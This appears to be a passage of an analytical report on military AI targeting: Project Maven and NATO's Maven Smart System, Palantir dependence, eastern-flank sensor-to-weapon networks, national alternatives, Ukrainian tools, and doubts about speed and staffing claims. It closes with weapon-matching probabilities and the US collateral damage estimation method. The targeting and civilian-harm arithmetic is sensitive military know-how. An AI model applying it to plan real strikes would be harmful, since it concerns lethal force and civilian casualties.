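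The same secrecy makes it harder to improve the software. Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model. Only the project's partners have access to the STORE videos. Liezenga and colleagues recommend investing in more collections of this kind, with more varied places and viewpoints. The French videos were all shot from the air and the Norwegian ones, partly in snow, all from the ground, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the camera's position. NATO has members from the Arctic to the Mediterranean and could collect a far more varied set if their governments agreed to share the images.

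## The Maven Smart System in the United States and NATO

The name "Maven" refers to two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which came later, is software that staff use to combine data, view the battlefield on a map and manage targets. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System and warned at the time against confusing its purchase with Project Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*.

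### From drone video to a targeting screen

Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, set up the project. Its stated aim was only to search drone footage for objects, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the price at about $70 million. Google was an early partner, but its employees protested against working on military AI, and in 2018 the company declined to renew its contract. CSIS writes that Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards.

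Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted at least 21 software and AI companies on the project. The contractor ECS Federal brought them in and later dropped some. Palantir became joint lead contractor when it took over most of the screens and the software that passes work from one person to the next. Several other companies supplied image recognition. A box marking an object on a Palantir screen may therefore come from another company's model, and anyone investigating an error needs to know which model produced it.

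Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained at a Palantir conference in March 2026 why the project changed direction. According to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript and summary of the talk, the team first assumed that soldiers would win if they had good image recognition. Then it ran the Scarlet Dragon exercises with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, people copied the software's detections from one system to another by hand. Stanley concluded that the real obstacle was how people passed on information and made decisions. The Maven Smart System followed in 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

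Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles and tested it with soldiers. One soldier said early on that AI for artillery didn't work. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and got the developers to improve it. Soldiers also sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. These cases are encouraging, but Probasco doesn't report how often soldiers failed to notice a drop in accuracy.

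The Pentagon split the work on Maven in 2022. NGA took the image recognition, which in 2023 became a "program of record", a formal programme with long-term funding, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the Maven Smart System, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that it become a program of record too. By then the United States was using the system on a large scale in the war on Iran. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

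### One detection on the screen

Suppose a drone films the launcher in the valley, and the staff handle it in the American version of the software. Probasco, CSIS and Stanley's demonstration describe roughly this sequence:

| Step | What the software does | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Collects video, satellite images, radar data and the positions of friendly forces | Databases and format conversion |
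| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible launcher | Image recognition |
| Map display | Places the detection beside other reports | Database and mapping |
| Nomination | Adds the detection to a board of targets | Database |
| Weapon options | Ranks the aircraft or other weapons available | Ranking algorithm |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Workflow software |
| Tasking | Sends the order to the chosen unit | Workflow software |
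| Record | Stores the damage assessment | Database |

Only the detection step needs image recognition. Most of the other steps involve storing, displaying and forwarding information, which office software has done for decades. The difficult part was connecting the military's systems to each other, which Stanley said took seven years.

A user nominates the launcher with three mouse clicks. It then appears as a card on a board whose columns, in Flecto's summary, are headed "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". The clicks put an object that a program had detected into a queue of things to attack. NATO's manual requires quality control, validation and positive identification before anyone fires. Stanley mentions none of these checks in the transcript, nor a legal adviser, but the talk lasted only ten minutes and the real system may well include them. It matters a great deal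 whether the software prevents the card from moving until somebody has recorded each check.

The ranking depends on what the user asks for. Flecto lists the criteria in the demonstration as weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions. The best match could reach the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If the user prioritises speed, an aircraft four minutes away with a large bomb will rank above one nine minutes away with a small bomb. If there were a farm 300 metres from the launcher, the aircraft with the small bomb might be the better choice. Flecto's list does not include expected harm to civilians, so the officer would have to add it from another source.

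The demonstration ended with a damage record of more than 95% destruction and no collateral damage. Real assessments are rarely so clear-cut, and a database will also store mistaken ones, as it would have stored the crews' claims to have destroyed 100 Scud launchers in 1991.

Users can also consult language models during this process, as a separate layer. CSIS describes tools that let them ask questions about uploaded documents, build assistants that draw on a headquarters' own information, and create new functions without writing code. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions in the American version, at least until the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the imagery agency, says that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. This could be useful, but the reliability of the patterns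 depends on the accuracy of the detections. If most of the alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a region with few launchers, a language model could produce a convincing pattern that reflects the movements of timber lorries rather than launchers.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System, from Probasco's study, is that the 18th Airborne Corps used the software to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

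The hundredfold difference is therefore in the number of staff. Probasco gives no time per target for either cell, and "matched" suggests that the corps was about as good as the older cell, not that it was faster. If both cells were as slow as the 60-minute chain in the earlier example, the corps would have needed 99% fewer staff but still missed almost every launcher.

Later accounts mix up the staff claim with claims about speed. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, summarising a July 2026 story in *The Times*, wrote that the software cuts decisions from hours to minutes. Its next paragraph said that 20 operators can do the work of about 2,000 specialists. A reader could think both figures came from the same test. The staff claim had already grown by April 2025, when Harici's *NATO buys AI-powered military system from Palantir* credited teams of 20 to 50 soldiers with work that had taken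 hundreds or thousands in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The claims about speed come from other sources. Stanley said that the steps in the demonstration used to take hours. CSIS cites an unnamed official, interviewed for a book on Project Maven, who said that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase. Neither says when the timing started and stopped. If it ended before legal review, for example, the commander would see much less of the gain.

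The comparison is weak even as a claim about staff. Probasco cites no source or measurement for it and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, correct identifications or something else. The study relied on interviews and on watching one exercise, and Probasco considered the operational details inappropriate to publish. The corps fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war. Satellites and communications also improved over those 20 years, independently of Maven.

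The two numbers may also cover different kinds of people, since the 20 worked in the cell itself but the 2,000 may include people elsewhere who supplied it with information. A fair count for the corps might then have to include the analysts who supplied its data, and perhaps the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. The true saving could still be large. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, told the *Financial Times* that such software can replace teams "doing quite boring tasks", which would seem to include copying coordinates between eight or nine systems.

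Army leaders have a more ambitious goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of them had to agree on each decision, they would have 36 seconds. Probasco calls these decisions "high-quality", but the exercises she describes do not establish that people can make good decisions at that rate.

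### NATO's purchase and rollout

NATO bought its version, MSS NATO, on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. It did not disclose the price. Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. A representative of SHAPE told Janes that Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries. That is a sensible reason to choose a product quickly, but without a competition NATO had no rival bids to compare on price or accuracy.

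The software first appeared in a NATO exercise in May 2025. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), more than 100 people attended training in Norway that August, some as users and others as developers. By March 2026 NATO had installed the software at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum, and planned to start installing it at Norfolk in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

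Three months later, on 22 June, the system reached full technical operational capability. NATO's communications agency informed SHAPE that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that SHAPE leads. Separately, NATO's security board accredited it for the alliance's classified network, so staff may now use it in real missions as well as exercises.

Neither milestone tests how well NATO can find and strike targets. Full technical capability means that the agency delivered what the headquarters had ordered, but SHAPE's announcement does not list those requirements or give figures for accuracy or time saved. Accreditation concerns the protection of secret data, not whether the system labels objects correctly. The announcement also describes installation across all the subordinate headquarters as still to come, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre.

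AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* covers a conference talk by the American colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force at SHAPE that runs the programme. He said the task force had connected 15 other systems by June. Users had built roughly 50 applications inside the software. By the time David spoke to SIGNAL Media for *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, there were more than 10,000 users. The task force had only eight people and planned to double in size. The US Army is developing an eight-hour course for operators of its own version, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. That may be enough time to learn how to operate the software, but probably not to learn when it tends to be wrong.

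Most of the uses that NATO has described in detail are in training. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) explains how the software drafts storylines for exercises and proposes moves for the simulated enemy, which planners then edit. In May 2026 the training centres were still working out how to measure the benefit, for instance by timing how long planners need to write a storyline. NATO may use the system for more than it discloses, and David wants it to connect sensors and weapons across the alliance. However, success in drafting exercises is not evidence that the software can identify a launcher.

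A country may supply a commercial satellite image on condition that NATO does not use it to choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that staff can now attach a "not for targeting" tag that keeps the image out of the targeting screens. The software thus enforces a condition that staff previously had to remember. But if the hidden image shows a school bus beside a launcher, the people deciding whether to strike may not see the bus.

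### Models from Mistral and Meta

According to SHAPE, MSS NATO can connect to any AI model. SHAPE has not said which tasks it gives to models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, or how well those models perform. Palantir lets commercial customers choose a language model from a catalogue, and NATO could in principle use a Mistral model to summarise reports and another company's model to query a database.

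Replacing an AI model on a classified network is harder than selecting another from a catalogue. When the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that officials could not easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Each new model can also make different mistakes, so a headquarters that has learnt that one model omits doubts from summaries would have to test its replacement from the beginning.

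NATO also lets outside companies add tools. The task force has connected products from French, German, Finnish and British firms, and its partnership with NATO DIANA, the alliance's start-up programme, drew 425 applications, from which it selected ten. These additions bring European firms into the system and make NATO less dependent on any single maker of models, but they do not reduce its dependence on Palantir, because they all connect to Palantir's software.

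### The dispute over dependence on Palantir

NATO's announcement in June did not mention Palantir. Alliance sources attributed the omission partly to unease about relying heavily on a company with CIA backing, according to Harici's *NATO deploys Palantir AI software to track Russian troop movements*, another summary of the story in *The Times*. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, said that NATO would fight "using Palantir" if it went to war.

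According to 24 Канал, *The Times* described a split among the allies, with France and Germany worried about depending on the American company Palantir, and Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supporting the system. Harici instead writes that the latter three already use Palantir's software in their own forces, which is not quite the same as supporting it in NATO. Opinion can also differ within a country. In June the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

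Germany's main concern is access to data. In April 2026 Daum, the head of the country's cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for the German forces. Digital Today reports that Daum objected more to how the system is run, with outside personnel involved, than to its technical performance. Daum found it hard to imagine giving a private American company access to national military databases.

French officials talk more about strategic independence. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, and the army has been testing its own system. France's domestic intelligence agency has decided to replace Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France could not accept new strategic digital dependencies, according to TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract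 in push for digital sovereignty*.

NATO answers that it already controls the system. According to David, NATO owns the data, keeps them on its own servers in its own data centre, and decides when to install updates. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* quotes David calling the system "NATO sovereign-owned". According to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, Mosley told Reuters that neither Palantir nor the American government can switch the software off remotely, and that customers can run it without Palantir staff.

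If these assurances are accurate, they address much of the worry about access and sudden shutdown, but they are less convincing about the longer term. If Washington forbade Palantir to send NATO updates, the installed version would keep running, but NATO would have to repair faults and close security gaps in software it did not write. Palantir's engineers were still among the developers of MSS NATO in August 2025. An exercise in which NATO ran and repaired the system for a month without them would be better evidence than another assurance, especially since two American officers lead the task force that gives these assurances.

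Recent events have made Europeans more suspicious. Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the military satellite service of the American company SpaceX, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, while American officials and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, gave other accounts. Maven is different because it runs on NATO's own computers and does not need a company's satellites, but the episode explains why some governments want stronger guarantees than a contract and a promise.

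Leaving Palantir will also get harder over time. NATO can copy its data to another system, but it would have to rebuild the applications and retrain the users. David expects hundreds of people to be building new software on the platform by the end of 2026. The alliance has spread its risk somewhat in air command. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, it signed contracts there with Palantir, the American firm Anduril and the French firm Athea in July 2026.

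A country can depend on Maven even if it refuses to buy the software. Germany already uses analyses that NATO and some of its members produce with Maven, so German commanders could be exposed to faults in the system or to decisions in Washington that affect it.

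## National targeting networks and the eastern flank

Most of the sensors and weapons in a NATO operation belong to member states, so a headquarters program such as MSS NATO covers only some of the steps from detection to strike. Britain, France and Germany are developing systems for their own forces, and the US Army is leading an effort to connect the allies' systems along the border with Russia and Belarus.

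### The eastern-flank network

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is a plan by NATO's land command and US Army Europe and Africa to link drones, satellites, ground sensors and weapons from Finland to Romania. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led its development, explains the reasoning in Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026). He expects that within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine, Russia could gather more troops near the border than NATO keeps there. Russian air defences and missiles would also make it hard to bring in reinforcements. After a war game in April 2025, the planners combined the ideas of using large numbers of cheap drones to destroy those defences and using uncrewed systems to defend the border. The US Army announced the plan that July, with the Baltic states as the first priority, according to Defense News (2025).

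Machines would do most of the early fighting in a border zone with few soldiers. If a Russian tank column entered the zone, cameras, acoustic sensors and long-endurance drones would detect it, and small attack drones would disrupt it. Artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would then destroy what was left. Rosenberg wants to save soldiers for manoeuvre and taking ground, because drones are easier to replace than people.

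A shared data network, the "data backbone", would connect these systems. Each country keeps its data in its own cloud and passes reports to the others, so that one country can detect a threat and another can fire at it. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that engineers who tested the network compared the present arrangement to a telephone switchboard, where every pair of systems needs its own connection. Twenty systems would need 190 connections, but only 20 if each connects to a common network.

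Officers call the result a "kill web", because a report can go from any sensor to any weapon instead of up one chain to a headquarters and back down. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal papers obtained by the German tabloid BILD describe nodes that take over when others fail. Libertatea's *Schimbare de strategie la NATO* reports that the same papers assign Maven to filter the combined data for commanders, who make the final decision.

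American officers describe the degree of autonomy in different ways. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, wants software to do "the most boring parts of flying" and people to choose the targets, according to Antena 3's *Planul NATO pentru un câmp de luptă „infestat” de drone*. In December 2026 Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, spoke of "autonomous kill webs", in which satellites would detect targets, ground robots and tethered drones would locate them, and strike drones would destroy them, all through one control station. Norrie said they would be part of the 2027 exercises, according to DeCamp's *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep* (2026). A control station suggests an operator, but it is unclear from Norrie's remarks whether the operator approves each strike or only starts the system.

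Parts of the network already work. In June 2026, engineers in Wiesbaden received Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish equipment, and six countries besides the United States had joined by the end of that week. In November, American and Romanian forces spent four days combining three radars from different manufacturers into one air picture without modifying them, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* that an initial capability against drones is due in 2027. The work so far shows that radar data can be shared across borders, but it does not establish that several countries can identify and strike a target together.

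It also cannot help against a target that no sensor detects. Around the time of the June test, a drone that no military system had detected came down near Luncavița in Romania, a few kilometres from Ukraine. Somebody saw it and rang the emergency number, according to *De la „kill chain” la „kill web”*, an opinion piece in Adevărul. Linked radars can cover some of each other's blind spots, but a valley that none of them covers needs another radar.

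### Britain's digital targeting web

Britain wants its digital targeting web to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all its forces. The web links systems including the army's ASGARD and the air force's NEXUS, which sends information directly between aircraft and ground units. The government promised a first basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027, according to the British Parliament's science office, POST.

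In 2025 the UK government announced more than £1 billion for its digital targeting web. The *UK Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026 gives it £1.8 billion. According to Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026*, this includes £740 million for connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons and £420 million for the underlying data services. At least £17 billion is to follow for the web and those services between 2030 and 2035.

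It will be hard to tell whether Britain has met its deadline. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) points out that the web has no defined end state, and that officials told industry they aimed to increase "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030", which almost any improvement would satisfy. In March 2026 a senior officer promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year, after a test with British commandos in Norway. RUSI expects NATO's exercise Steadfast Defender in 2027 to be the real test.

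The British Army's ASGARD is further along. The army awarded contracts in January 2025 and four months later took a prototype to exercise Hedgehog in Estonia, where French and Estonian troops also used it. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that it had cut the time needed to "see, decide, and strike" from hours to minutes, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. DSEI Gateway's *UK trials Asgard digital targeting web* (2025) quotes an army spokesperson as saying that the brigade could act "10 times faster and further" than a year before.

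In May 2026 a British-led NATO headquarters in a disused London Underground station rehearsed a war in the Baltic states set in 2030. The scenario needed more than 5,000 drones a day, but the British Army could then field only a few hundred, and the staff relied partly on software that much of the army did not yet have, according to Știrile ProTV's *Scenariu de război în Europa*, which summarises a Sky News report.

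### French and German alternatives

France is building an AI platform called Arcadia from the products of several suppliers. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the country's procurement agency, expects the first contracts in 2026 and a first version in mid-2027, according to *Wer kann Palantir in Europa ersetzen?*, a Reuters report on cash.ch.

Germany ruled out Maven in April 2026 over access to its data, and by September it was assessing 30 other tools, most of them from German companies. Its cyber command expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, according to The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military*. By November only a handful of options remained. A person familiar with the selection told Reuters that these could do less than Palantir's software but should provide 80% of what Germany needs within a year. Much depends on what the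 other 20% includes, because an officer can work around a clumsy map more easily than a missing link to the no-strike list.

One likely contender is Clarity, which the Munich company Helsing presented that month. Helsing says the software proposes a target only when several independent sources agree, that an operator selects every target and approves every handover to a weapon, and that the system records who decided. Clarity runs on the customer's own computers, according to news.at's *Helsing gegen Palantir*. These would be sensible safeguards, but the product is new and the description comes from its manufacturer.

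German distrust extends beyond American companies. France and Germany pledged to build a European alternative to Palantir, but German officials later worried that the French-led project would create another dependency. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, has asked how the national platforms will work together, given that Germany always fights in alliances.

### What the allies took from Ukraine

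Walker compared ASGARD to the system Ukraine uses to find and strike Russian forces. The designers of the eastern-flank network also drew on Ukraine's experience, though Colonel Teddy Kleisner stressed that the network is not a copy of Delta, the best-known Ukrainian system.

Delta is a shared digital map where drone crews, observers and intelligence staff enter what they find for other units to see. Its Target Hub module helps staff plan and direct fire. Ukraine's digital ministry credits Delta with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. That figure doesn't measure speed, and it excludes strikes that missed or hit the wrong target.

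Ukrainian volunteers developed Kropyva, an app for ordinary tablets. An observer or drone pilot marks a target on the map, and the app calculates how the gunners should aim. It replaces paper maps and hand calculation, but officers still choose which gun fires.

After an observer enters a target, GIS Arta compares the guns, mortars and other weapons within range and proposes a suitable unit, much as a taxi app finds a nearby driver. This lets a commander keep guns far apart, which makes them harder to destroy, and still direct several at one target. *The Times* reported in May 2022 that GIS Arta had cut targeting from 20 minutes to one. A howitzer shell takes roughly a minute to fly 20 kilometres, so the one minute probably ends with the order to fire, not the impact.

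NATO can copy Ukraine's targeting software more easily than the conditions in which Ukraine uses it. A Ukrainian observer and a Ukrainian gun crew serve the same government and follow the same rules. If a Lithuanian radar finds a target for a German battery, the software can match the target to the battery in a second, but the two governments may have different rules about what the battery may attack and how much civilian harm is acceptable.

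### What the speed claims measure

Norrie made perhaps the boldest recent claim, that AI had cut work that took "days and weeks" to minutes. The claim was about the "repeatable, data-heavy steps of the targeting cycle", which may well exclude legal review and the commander's approval. Brigadier General Curtis King, who commands US Army air defences in Europe, said that a network can process a fire mission "within milliseconds", according to DVIDS's *Air Defense General Talks Deterrence at LANDEURO*. That figure covers the handling of data a sensor has already produced. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that ARX Robotics claims a tenfold gain from connecting its ground robot to ASGARD in Kenya.

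| Claim | Who made it | Start and end of the clock | Setting | Errors counted in the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD: hours to minutes | Head of the British Army | "See" to "strike", not defined further | Exercise, Estonia | No |
| ASGARD: 10 times faster | British Army spokesperson | Not defined | Exercise, Estonia | No |
| Robot with ASGARD: 10 times faster | ARX Robotics | "Sense" to "effect", not defined further | Exercise, Kenya | No |
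| Days or weeks to minutes | Norrie | Some data-heavy steps only | Not specified | No |
| Milliseconds | King | Passing on the data to processing the fire mission | Description of a capability | No |
| GIS Arta: 20 minutes to one | *The Times* | Not defined | Combat | No |

These claims cannot be ranked against each other because they cover different intervals. In its statement to Parliament on its investment plan, the British government promised to shorten yet another interval, the time "from decision to strike". A force could achieve that with a faster missile, even if detection and review took as long as before.

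The lack of error counts is odd for the exercises in particular, because the organisers know where every vehicle is and can count how many targets the staff identified correctly, missed or confused with something else. In combat, nobody may ever learn what a destroyed vehicle was. The organisers could publish their counts alongside the time from first detection to simulated impact without revealing much about the software.

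### One platform or several

Suppose each national platform, and each connection between two platforms, works 98% of the time and fails independently. If four allies share one central platform, all of them lose it 2% of the time. If each has its own, all four fail together about once in six million cases. But a Lithuanian radar can then guide a German gun only if both countries' platforms and the connection between them work, and that combination fails almost 6% of the time. Separate platforms therefore protect each country's ability to defend itself but make cooperation somewhat less reliable.

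In practice, failures are rarely independent. Four platforms that rely on the same satellites or the same cloud company can all stop at once. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* reports that Iranian drones struck large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. A central platform can guard against such an attack by keeping copies in several places, and the eastern-flank network is supposed to let each node keep working when cut off.

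A shared platform should cost less at first, because the allies pay for one product and train people on one system. Separate platforms repeat much of that work, and every update may break a connection to someone else's software. But a customer with only one possible supplier has little power to resist a price rise. NATO has not disclosed what it paid for Maven, so outsiders cannot properly compare that price with Britain's £1.8 billion.

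National control is the strongest argument for having several platforms. ECFR, a European think tank, proposes that Europeans depend on allies for what they can replace but never for what an ally could switch off, which in its view includes mission software. A system can be labelled national and still fail that standard. Palantir helped develop ASGARD, according to Lebanon24's *الناتو يحاكي حرباً شاملة مع روسيا*, which summarises a *Politico* report. The British Army declined to name the suppliers of the 2025 prototype.

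The allies are heading for a mixture of national platforms, a common network and Maven at NATO headquarters. This is probably the only arrangement that France and Germany would accept. Its military drawback, which governments seldom mention, is that a country that controls its own data can withhold a report its neighbour needs.

### Deterrence and the time for political decisions

Rosenberg bases the case for the eastern-flank network on Russia's preference for seizing ground quickly and leaving others to reverse the result, as it tried to do in Georgia in 2008, in Crimea in 2014 and at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Against NATO, Russia might take territory before 32 governments could agree on a response, then threaten to use nuclear weapons against any attempt to retake it. Punishing Russia afterwards would be slow and costly. If NATO could find and destroy the first Russian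 columns within hours, Russia would have little to gain from attacking.

This can deter Russia only if Russia believes that NATO has enough weapons as well as fast software. Rosenberg himself considers industrial production the main obstacle. Until production rises, a faster network would mostly cause NATO to use up its drones sooner.

The number of targets is a better reason to use AI than to rush the review of each target. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands US Army long-range fires in Europe, speaks of having to strike 1,500 targets a day, which he says is more than any number of analysts could prepare by hand. He may be right about preparation, but spending 20 minutes reviewing each target would take only about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, and an alliance of 32 countries could train that many.

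Critics worry about the effect of AI in the days before a war. A 2025 UN report, cited by POST, warned that AI could accelerate crises and lower the threshold for conflict. In early 2022 Russia assembled at least 150,000 soldiers near Ukraine under cover of exercises. Sensors could have counted the tanks but could not have shown whether the Kremlin would order an attack. If both sides have networks that can destroy an army within hours, each may fear that waiting means losing, and a government may have to decide on the basis of a first report.

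First reports can be wrong. Defence24's *East Front News #122* reports that investigators confirmed that three objects that came down in Poland on 20 November 2026 were Russian cruise missiles, not drones. It also describes a case in which a short delay helped. A Polish commander authorised forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they held fire because of the danger to civilians, and the drone turned back east.

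Faster detection can also give politicians more time. If a column is six hours from the border and staff need four hours to confirm what it is, the government has two hours to decide. Cutting confirmation to half an hour would give it five and a half. The extra time disappears if commanders use it to fire earlier. Whether the network calms or worsens a crisis therefore depends largely on who may authorise the first strike and whether it may come before Russian troops cross the border.

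Official descriptions leave some doubt about this. Rosenberg describes a defence that prevents Russia from taking ground. According to Mint's *NATO's Top Commander Lays Out Plan to Thwart a Russian Attack*, General Alexus Grynkewich, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, wants to stop an invasion without completely destroying the enemy, partly to limit the risk of nuclear escalation. But Stanciuc summarises the goal of the leaked plan as hitting a Russian attack "before it moves", and the London exercise rehearsed strikes as far away as St Petersburg.

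NATO could delegate authority in advance to attack forces that have entered allied territory, but require a political decision for any strike across the border. This would reduce the risk of a misread exercise starting a war. It would also leave Russian missile launchers and assembly areas safe in the first hours, when destroying them would help the defenders most.

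## Choosing a weapon, estimating civilian harm and applying the law

However fast a network passes on a target, staff still have to choose a weapon that will probably work, estimate how many civilians it may kill or injure, and decide whether the law allows the attack. The first two tasks involve a lot of arithmetic, which software can do faster than people, but deciding whether the expected harm is excessive involves much less arithmetic.

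### Matching a weapon to the target

Planners start from the damage the commander wants. Cutting a railway siding for a week takes a much smaller explosion than collapsing twelve bunkers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), an earlier edition of the US targeting manual, planners then enter the target's size, shape and hardness into a computer model, along with the attacking aircraft's speed, height and dive angle. The model calculates how likely a weapon is to cause the desired damage, or how many weapons are needed to cause it.

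If each weapon has a probability p of causing the damage, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of n weapons succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each bomb works 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of two works is 84%. A third bomb raises that to 94%, but also increases the amount of explosive used near the village by 50%.

The formula overstates the chance of success if the bombs can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coordinates are wrong, in which case every bomb misses. If the coordinates are right, each bomb works two thirds of the time. A single bomb still succeeds 60% of the time, but two succeed only 80% of the time, and no number of bombs can raise the chance above 90%.

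A strike's accuracy depends on how close the weapon lands to its aimpoint and how precisely the staff know the target's position. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the American manual on estimating civilian harm, analysts combine these two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the staff's coordinates are within 8 metres of the target 90% of the time, the combined error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. With a perfectly guided bomb, it would still be 8 metres.

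Flight time matters if the target may leave. If the launcher stays in place for 20 minutes on average, a missile that arrives in 5 minutes and works 60% of the time has a 47% chance of destroying it, while a bomb that arrives in 15 minutes and works 90% of the time has a 43% chance. The bomb is clearly better against the depot, which cannot leave. Availability may matter more than either calculation, because the aircraft may be under repair, need a tanker that is in use elsewhere, or carry the last two bombs of their kind.

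Software is good at comparing many such combinations. Suppose aircraft A has a 90% chance of destroying a launcher and an 80% chance of destroying a radar, while aircraft B's chances are 80% and 30%. If a planner sends the best aircraft, A, to the launcher and B to the radar, they will destroy 1.2 targets on average. Sending A to the radar and B to the launcher raises the average to 1.6. A person can work this out by hand for two aircraft, but 80 aircraft and 200 targets have too many possible combinations.

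The program maximises only the quantity its designers chose, which in this example is the number of targets destroyed. The commander's wish to save two missiles for next week, or the presence of a farm beside the launcher, affects the result only if somebody has turned it into a number or a limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that the models behind the probabilities cover only a weapon's direct effects, not whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target. Planners have to account for such losses separately. If one aircraft carries both bombs and has a 10% chance of not arriving, the 84% falls to 76%.

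### How the American method estimates civilian harm

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and normally uses the American one. NATO's 2021 manual cites the 2018 edition of that method, and the syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued for new analysts cites a July 2024 edition. The description here follows the 2015 edition, so some details may have changed. Some allies have also published guidance, such as *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) from CICDE, the French centre for joint doctrine.

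The analyst draws a circle around the target, or a wider outline if the target is large. The circle's radius is the distance at which the risk from the weapon's effects falls to a level the Joint Chiefs accept, plus an allowance for inaccuracy. If no civilian buildings or other protected sites are inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst goes on to the next level, which normally means a smaller circle and tighter restrictions on the weapon.

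| Level | What the analyst examines | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the staff have identified the target and may attack it, whether civilians use it, toxic hazards, and a circle large enough for almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A circle for guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A circle for one particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
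| 4 | How well the nearby buildings would withstand the blast | That warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target |
| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties by day, at night and during special events | An attack within the casualty limit, if necessary only at certain times |

Even a "low" result leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the method accepts a chance of just under 10% that a person standing in the open in a summer uniform is seriously wounded. If 50 people stood just outside the circle, the attack could seriously wound almost five of them on average. Level 4 deals with damage to buildings instead, because it assumes that civilians are indoors.

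The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorise five ways of reducing the danger:

- A delayed fuse lets the warhead bury itself before it explodes, so that the ground or the target building absorbs most of the fragments. The crater still throws out debris.
- A fuse that sets off the warhead in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but increases the danger to people outdoors.
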